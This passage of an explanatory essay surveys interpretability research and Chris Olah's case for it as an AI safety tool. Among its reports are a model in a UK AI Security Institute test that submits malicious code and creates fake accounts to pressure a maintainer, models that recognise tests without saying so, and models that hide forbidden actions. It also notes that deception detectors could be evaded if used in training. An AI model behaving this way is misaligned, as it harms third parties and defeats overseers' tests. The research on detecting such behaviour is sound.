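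Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a stand-in for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder learns to do the neurons' computation, and its features can act directly on any later layer. For each prompt, the researchers added error terms to correct for differences between the stand-in and the real model. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others, removed the minor features and grouped the rest by meaning.

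One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

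A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it. They suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". This change in the answer matters more than the effects on other features, some of which would have matched the graph whatever the real model did, because of how the experiment holds earlier layers in place.

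Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method also took as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to explain these patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

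### Do simpler methods work better?

Most of the results so far come from Anthropic's own examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on 500 concepts, using two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and the autoencoders Google had published for them. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

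The detection test measured how well each method could recognise text containing the concept. Its score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
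| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference-in-means, a very simple method, averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat the autoencoders on both tests.

Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to the features' automatic labels, which were often shallow. The last row of the table supports this for detection. When they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best matched their examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a method that only counted words reached 0.914, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

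In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a different supervised procedure and got steering scores close to LoRA's. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

These results conflict less with *Scaling Monosemanticity* than they first appear to. Templeton and colleagues had also tried subtracting activations, using only the few examples they had used to find each feature. The resulting directions were impossible to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model. AxBench gave its methods 144 examples per concept. A simpler method is probably better for someone who already knows the concept and can collect that many examples. An autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, like the internal conflict that preceded Claude's false claim to have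 forgotten a word.

Thomas Heap and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, and the features scored about as interpretable on automated tests as those from trained models. A random network still receives real text, so a feature for a particular word, like those in Bricken and colleagues' scrambled model, can come straight from the input. A good interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and experiments like the swap of Texas for California provide much stronger evidence.

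Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025, after simple classifiers trained on the model's activations outperformed them at detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later described a wider change of approach in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its work by measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models, and favors whichever method does best on them.

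### New methods in 2026

Research on circuits has continued, and AI now does more of the work. In Lindsey and colleagues' study, people grouped and labelled the features in each graph. *ADAG* (2026) automates this by grouping features that play similar roles, then having one language model propose a description of each group and another score the description. In 2026 Anthropic also introduced natural language autoencoders, which are meant to turn what is happening inside Claude into ordinary text.

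Olah had mixed feelings about this kind of automation in 2024, though his team already used Claude to label features. He said the labels were often true but too general to capture what was specific about a feature. He also wanted people to understand neural networks for themselves, and admitted that this might be partly a matter of taste, like a mathematician's dislike of computer proofs. His more practical worry was that an unsafe model might mislead the people who rely on it to check another model, much as a compiler that contains malware can insert it into the next compiler it builds. He did not think this was a big concern yet, but wondered whether it would become one as the models doing the checking grew more powerful.

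## Why does Olah think AI safety needs this understanding, and how has his case held up?

Olah's case for interpretability starts from the limits of testing. Developers can check how a model behaves on their datasets and in situations they have thought of, but people will also use it in situations nobody anticipated. He told 80,000 Hours that he had no confident view of what the safety problem would look like, because he had so often been wrong about machine learning. He therefore wanted a way to find "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had predicted.

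### What tests can miss

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Suppose developers reward a model for helpful answers. A model that tries to help and one that only tries to get the reward may behave identically while someone is grading them, but differently once helping no longer earns the reward. Olah hoped researchers could tell the two apart by looking inside them.

He already saw a mild version of this in 2021. Large language models sometimes gave a false answer to a question they answered correctly when someone phrased it differently. The models had the ability but did not use it as the user wanted.

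In a more serious case in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers questioned the model separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful, so its answers were a poor guide to its behaviour.

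Olah's own example of an unexpected finding came from CLIP, the model with neurons that respond to written words. His group found neurons for almost every trait that US law protects from discrimination, including age, religion, disability and pregnancy. They also found one for parenthood, which responded to things like children's drawings. Researchers who tested models for bias mostly looked at race and gender, and few would have thought to check whether a model treated parents unfairly. Olah also said he would not have guessed "in a hundred years" that about 5% of CLIP's last layer dealt with geography.

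A neuron for pregnancy shows that CLIP can recognise pregnancy, but not that it treats pregnant women differently. That would still have to be tested, so the main benefit of looking inside the model was to suggest what to test. Olah did not want to delete such neurons. He thought one that responded to slurs and pornography might help CLIP match an offensive picture with a caption that objected to it.

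When Wiblin asked whether interpretability had ever helped fix a model, Olah knew of no example. He had mixed feelings about this, because it also meant his research had not made models more capable.

### What partial success would be worth

Olah described several ways interpretability could contribute to safety. He started with the most ambitious, in which researchers would understand everything inside a very powerful AI system and could be confident that it was not lying to or manipulating people.

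People might also learn from an AI system by studying what it has learned, rather than having it act in the world or give advice. Olah calls this "microscope AI." He finds the idea beautiful but thinks it would be harder to achieve than the alternatives and probably less competitive. It appeals to him partly because he fears a future in which AI is safe but people live happily in a world they no longer understand.

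Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, wrote about microscope AI in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The post also covered auditing models for problems, using what researchers learn to design better models, and giving models feedback on how they reach their answers.

If full understanding proves impossible, researchers might still understand one critical part of a model. For example, they might understand its social reasoning well enough to tell whether it is manipulating someone. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time. A developer who found a serious problem could start over. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a second try at a golf shot.

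Wiblin objected that finding 80% of problems would not reassure people who expect a single mistake to be catastrophic. A simple calculation supports his objection. If a check has an 80% chance of catching each dangerous system and developers build five, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Olah replied that he still hoped to catch everything, but that even an unreliable check could show society how common safety problems are. He thought it was very hard to get people to coordinate around an abstract danger, and much easier with concrete examples of weaker systems being manipulative or treacherous.

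To estimate how common problems are, however, researchers need to know how many their audits miss. When audits find a problem in 10% of models, the true share is 12.5% if they catch four in five problems, but 50% if they catch one in five. One way to measure the share that audits catch is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether auditors can work out what is wrong with it.

### Will it work on large models?

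The objection about scale scared Olah most. He said he was "relatively optimistic", though this might mean only that he put the chance of success above 50%, and he suspected that even this was slightly delusional.

A language model with 200 billion weights is 4 million times larger than the largest circuit Olah's group had understood, which had 50,000 weights. He hoped to close part of this gap by using recurring patterns, such as the symmetry that made the curve detectors about 50 times easier to understand. He also thought that society might one day pay 1,000 people to audit networks. If about 10 people were doing this work in 2021, that would be a 100-fold increase. Combining the two gives a factor of 5,000, which still leaves the model 800 times too large, and few circuits are as regular as the curve detectors.

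Olah therefore put more hope in larger structures. He had seen clusters of neurons with similar functions, and regions where all the weights followed one pattern, a little like tissue in a body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't need to examine the foot, researchers worried about manipulation could find the part of the network involved in social reasoning and study only that in detail. Circuits would be the foundation for checking claims about the larger structures, as axioms are in mathematics. On the Lex Fridman Podcast three years later, he was still asking whether networks had anything like organs.

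He also expected larger models to be easier to read in some respects, because weak models often muddle concepts together. Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with him and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, returns to this idea in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, and blames the network's architecture and weak research tools. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons become easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

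If this is right, Olah's original method was better than he later believed. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and it conflicts with the explanation that led Anthropic to sparse autoencoders. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how trillions of weights combine the neurons.

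A much larger community of neuroscientists has studied the brain for decades without coming close to understanding it, which is discouraging for interpretability. Olah answered that artificial networks are far easier to study because researchers can record every neuron on any input and read every connection. Vision models also reuse the same neuron at every position in an image, so they may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network.

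A listener asked whether a superintelligent system might have thoughts that people can't understand. Olah answered with an analogy from the designer Bret Victor. People can't hear ultrasound, but they can see it by connecting a microphone to a screen, and tools might similarly help them understand unfamiliar ideas. Olah accepted that this might fail for systems beyond some level of ability, but thought it would be a big win to understand systems up to human level and somewhat beyond.

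### Letting AI do the reading

AI could also do the interpretability work. In 2021 Olah called this a good fallback but not his favourite option. He wanted people to understand the models, and he worried that proposals for automation combined immature ideas from alignment research with immature ideas about circuits, which created more ways to fail.

Automation has since gone a long way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to describe what is going on inside the original. The first copy receives a list of activations, h, and describes it in words. The second sees only the description and tries to work out the activations, giving its own version, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error,

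|h − ĥ|².

The description is the only link between the two copies, so it has to carry information about the activations. The explanations became more informative during training and could include facts about users that the model had inferred from context, such as their occupation.

But the training does not directly reward explanations for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could, in principle, learn descriptions that work well for them but mislead a person. Both also start as copies of the model being examined, which is close to Olah's 2024 worry about using an unsafe model to check another. It therefore matters that the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

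They also gave the tool to AI agents and asked them to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Tests like this can show how often an audit misses something, although a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

AI can now fix some alignment failures too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked autonomously on 10 kinds of failure, including privacy violations. For each, it found changes to training that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the model less capable. These benchmarks measure failures that people already know about, so the results do not remove Olah's original reason for looking inside models.

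### What it has found in Claude

Anthropic now uses interpretability to assess new models before release. The most important use so far has been to check whether the other tests can be trusted. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and it may not reveal this in its answer or written reasoning.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented being tested, and suppressed them while the model ran. Suppressing them made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some tests, according to its system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each release. The original results had so far made the model look a little safer than it was. Neel Nanda noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

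During the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed further cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July incident with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour alone cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

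Interpretability changed what Anthropic knew about its tests of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which supports Olah's argument that looking inside a model can reveal things its behaviour doesn't show. However, Anthropic released both models. There would be much stronger evidence that interpretability makes AI safer if it led a company to hold back a model that had passed every other test.

Amodei said in the Fridman episode that developers should keep interpretability out of training so that it remains an independent test. If they trained a model until a deception detector stopped going off, the model might become honest, or it might learn to represent deception in a way the detector misses. That risk is a reason to be cautious about giving models feedback on how they reach their answers, one of the ideas in Hubinger's 2019 post. A weaker form of the problem arises if developers keep changing a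 model until it passes the audit.

### How much should safety depend on it?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He feared that very powerful AI might arrive before researchers understood it.

The following month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the whole approach was a mistake. They compared neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour people can't explain part by part. They thought years of effort had produced little, and recommended starting from high-level patterns in the activations instead of from neurons and circuits.

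The Sonnet 4.5 result fits their advice fairly well, because simple directions were enough to expose the problem. Olah had also wanted to study larger structures, so the disagreement is about whether researchers can trust a high-level description without understanding the details beneath it.

Nanda took a middle position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), arguing that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests would be reliable enough alone and that developers should combine several imperfect methods. In 2021, Olah had similarly hoped for a portfolio of research agendas so that safety would not depend on his.

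One of the methods Nanda favours is the probe, the kind of simple classifier that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. It scores the model's activations with a weighted sum, much as a neuron does, and takes little enough compute to run while people are using the model. But a probe finds only what someone has decided to look for, so it can't replace the open-ended search that Olah had in mind.

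Nanda's team is just as practical in choosing what to work on. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025), the team looks for problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and where its skills give it an advantage over other researchers.

Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction, which is close to Olah's interest in larger structures.

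One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason is that models have begun to cause incidents, and investigators need to know what led to them. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

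The team has moved from the first outcome on Olah's 2021 list towards catching particular problems. Interpretability is needed much as he predicted, but the method he favoured has not yet met that need. Amodei's target also looks distant, because successes with a few models and with planted problems do not show that researchers can detect most problems.

### Should safety researchers build frontier models?

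Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which builds the models it examines. Olah defended that arrangement in 2021, when the company had 17 employees. He thought that larger models were all but inevitable and that some problems appear only in them. Small models struggle to say anything coherent, so researchers can't use them to study lying. He estimated that safety researchers who depend on other people's models work one to three years behind. Academics are furthest behind, while a team that works inside an AI company but isn't closely involved in training might lag by a year or as little as six months.

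He illustrated the argument with made-up numbers. Suppose one company spends 5% of its effort on safety and Anthropic spends 50%, and access to the largest models makes safety research 20 times as effective. Anthropic would then get 10 × 20 = 200 times as much safety research from the same total effort. Olah said the result depended most on his belief in the effectiveness multiplier.

The later record only partly supports him. Outsiders can examine a company's model before release only if the company allows it. But outsiders using open models discovered the circle of weekdays and ran the AxBench comparison, so a multiplier of 20 seems too high for basic research.

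Olah also had an argument for people who think large models are too dangerous to build at all. Those people would need a dramatic slowdown, perhaps a ban on models above a certain size, and he thought governments would agree to one only if they saw compelling evidence of danger. He believed researchers could get that evidence only by working with large models.

Olah took seriously the obvious objection that Anthropic speeds up the race it worries about. He said the effect would depend on how the company behaved, including whether its models were larger than everyone else's and whether it released flashy demos that encouraged others to invest. In 2024, Fridman introduced Claude as often at the top of most benchmark rankings, so the objection is stronger now than when Olah first answered it.

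Amodei replied on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic can also start a "race to the top". Anthropic funded interpretability for three or four years without any commercial use for it, and this often drew job candidates. He encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and other companies then set up interpretability teams. This may well have helped the field grow, but it does not show that the benefit outweighs the effect of adding another strong competitor.

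In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. That decision matters for Olah's case because finding a dangerous flaw gives a developer a second chance only if the developer is willing to stop.

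How much this matters depends partly on how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), uses a graph by Olah to illustrate different levels of difficulty. He thinks current models are mostly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks good if its present approach can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

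Olah has since become more open about the limits of what AI companies can do. On May 25, 2026, he spoke at the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone* (Wagman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He argued that they should not be left to steer the technology alone, according to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*. He ended by asking religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments "to look closely" at AI, Guzik reports in *Anthropic’s Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation*. By his reasoning in 2021, these groups will be one to three years behind unless the companies give them early access to the models.
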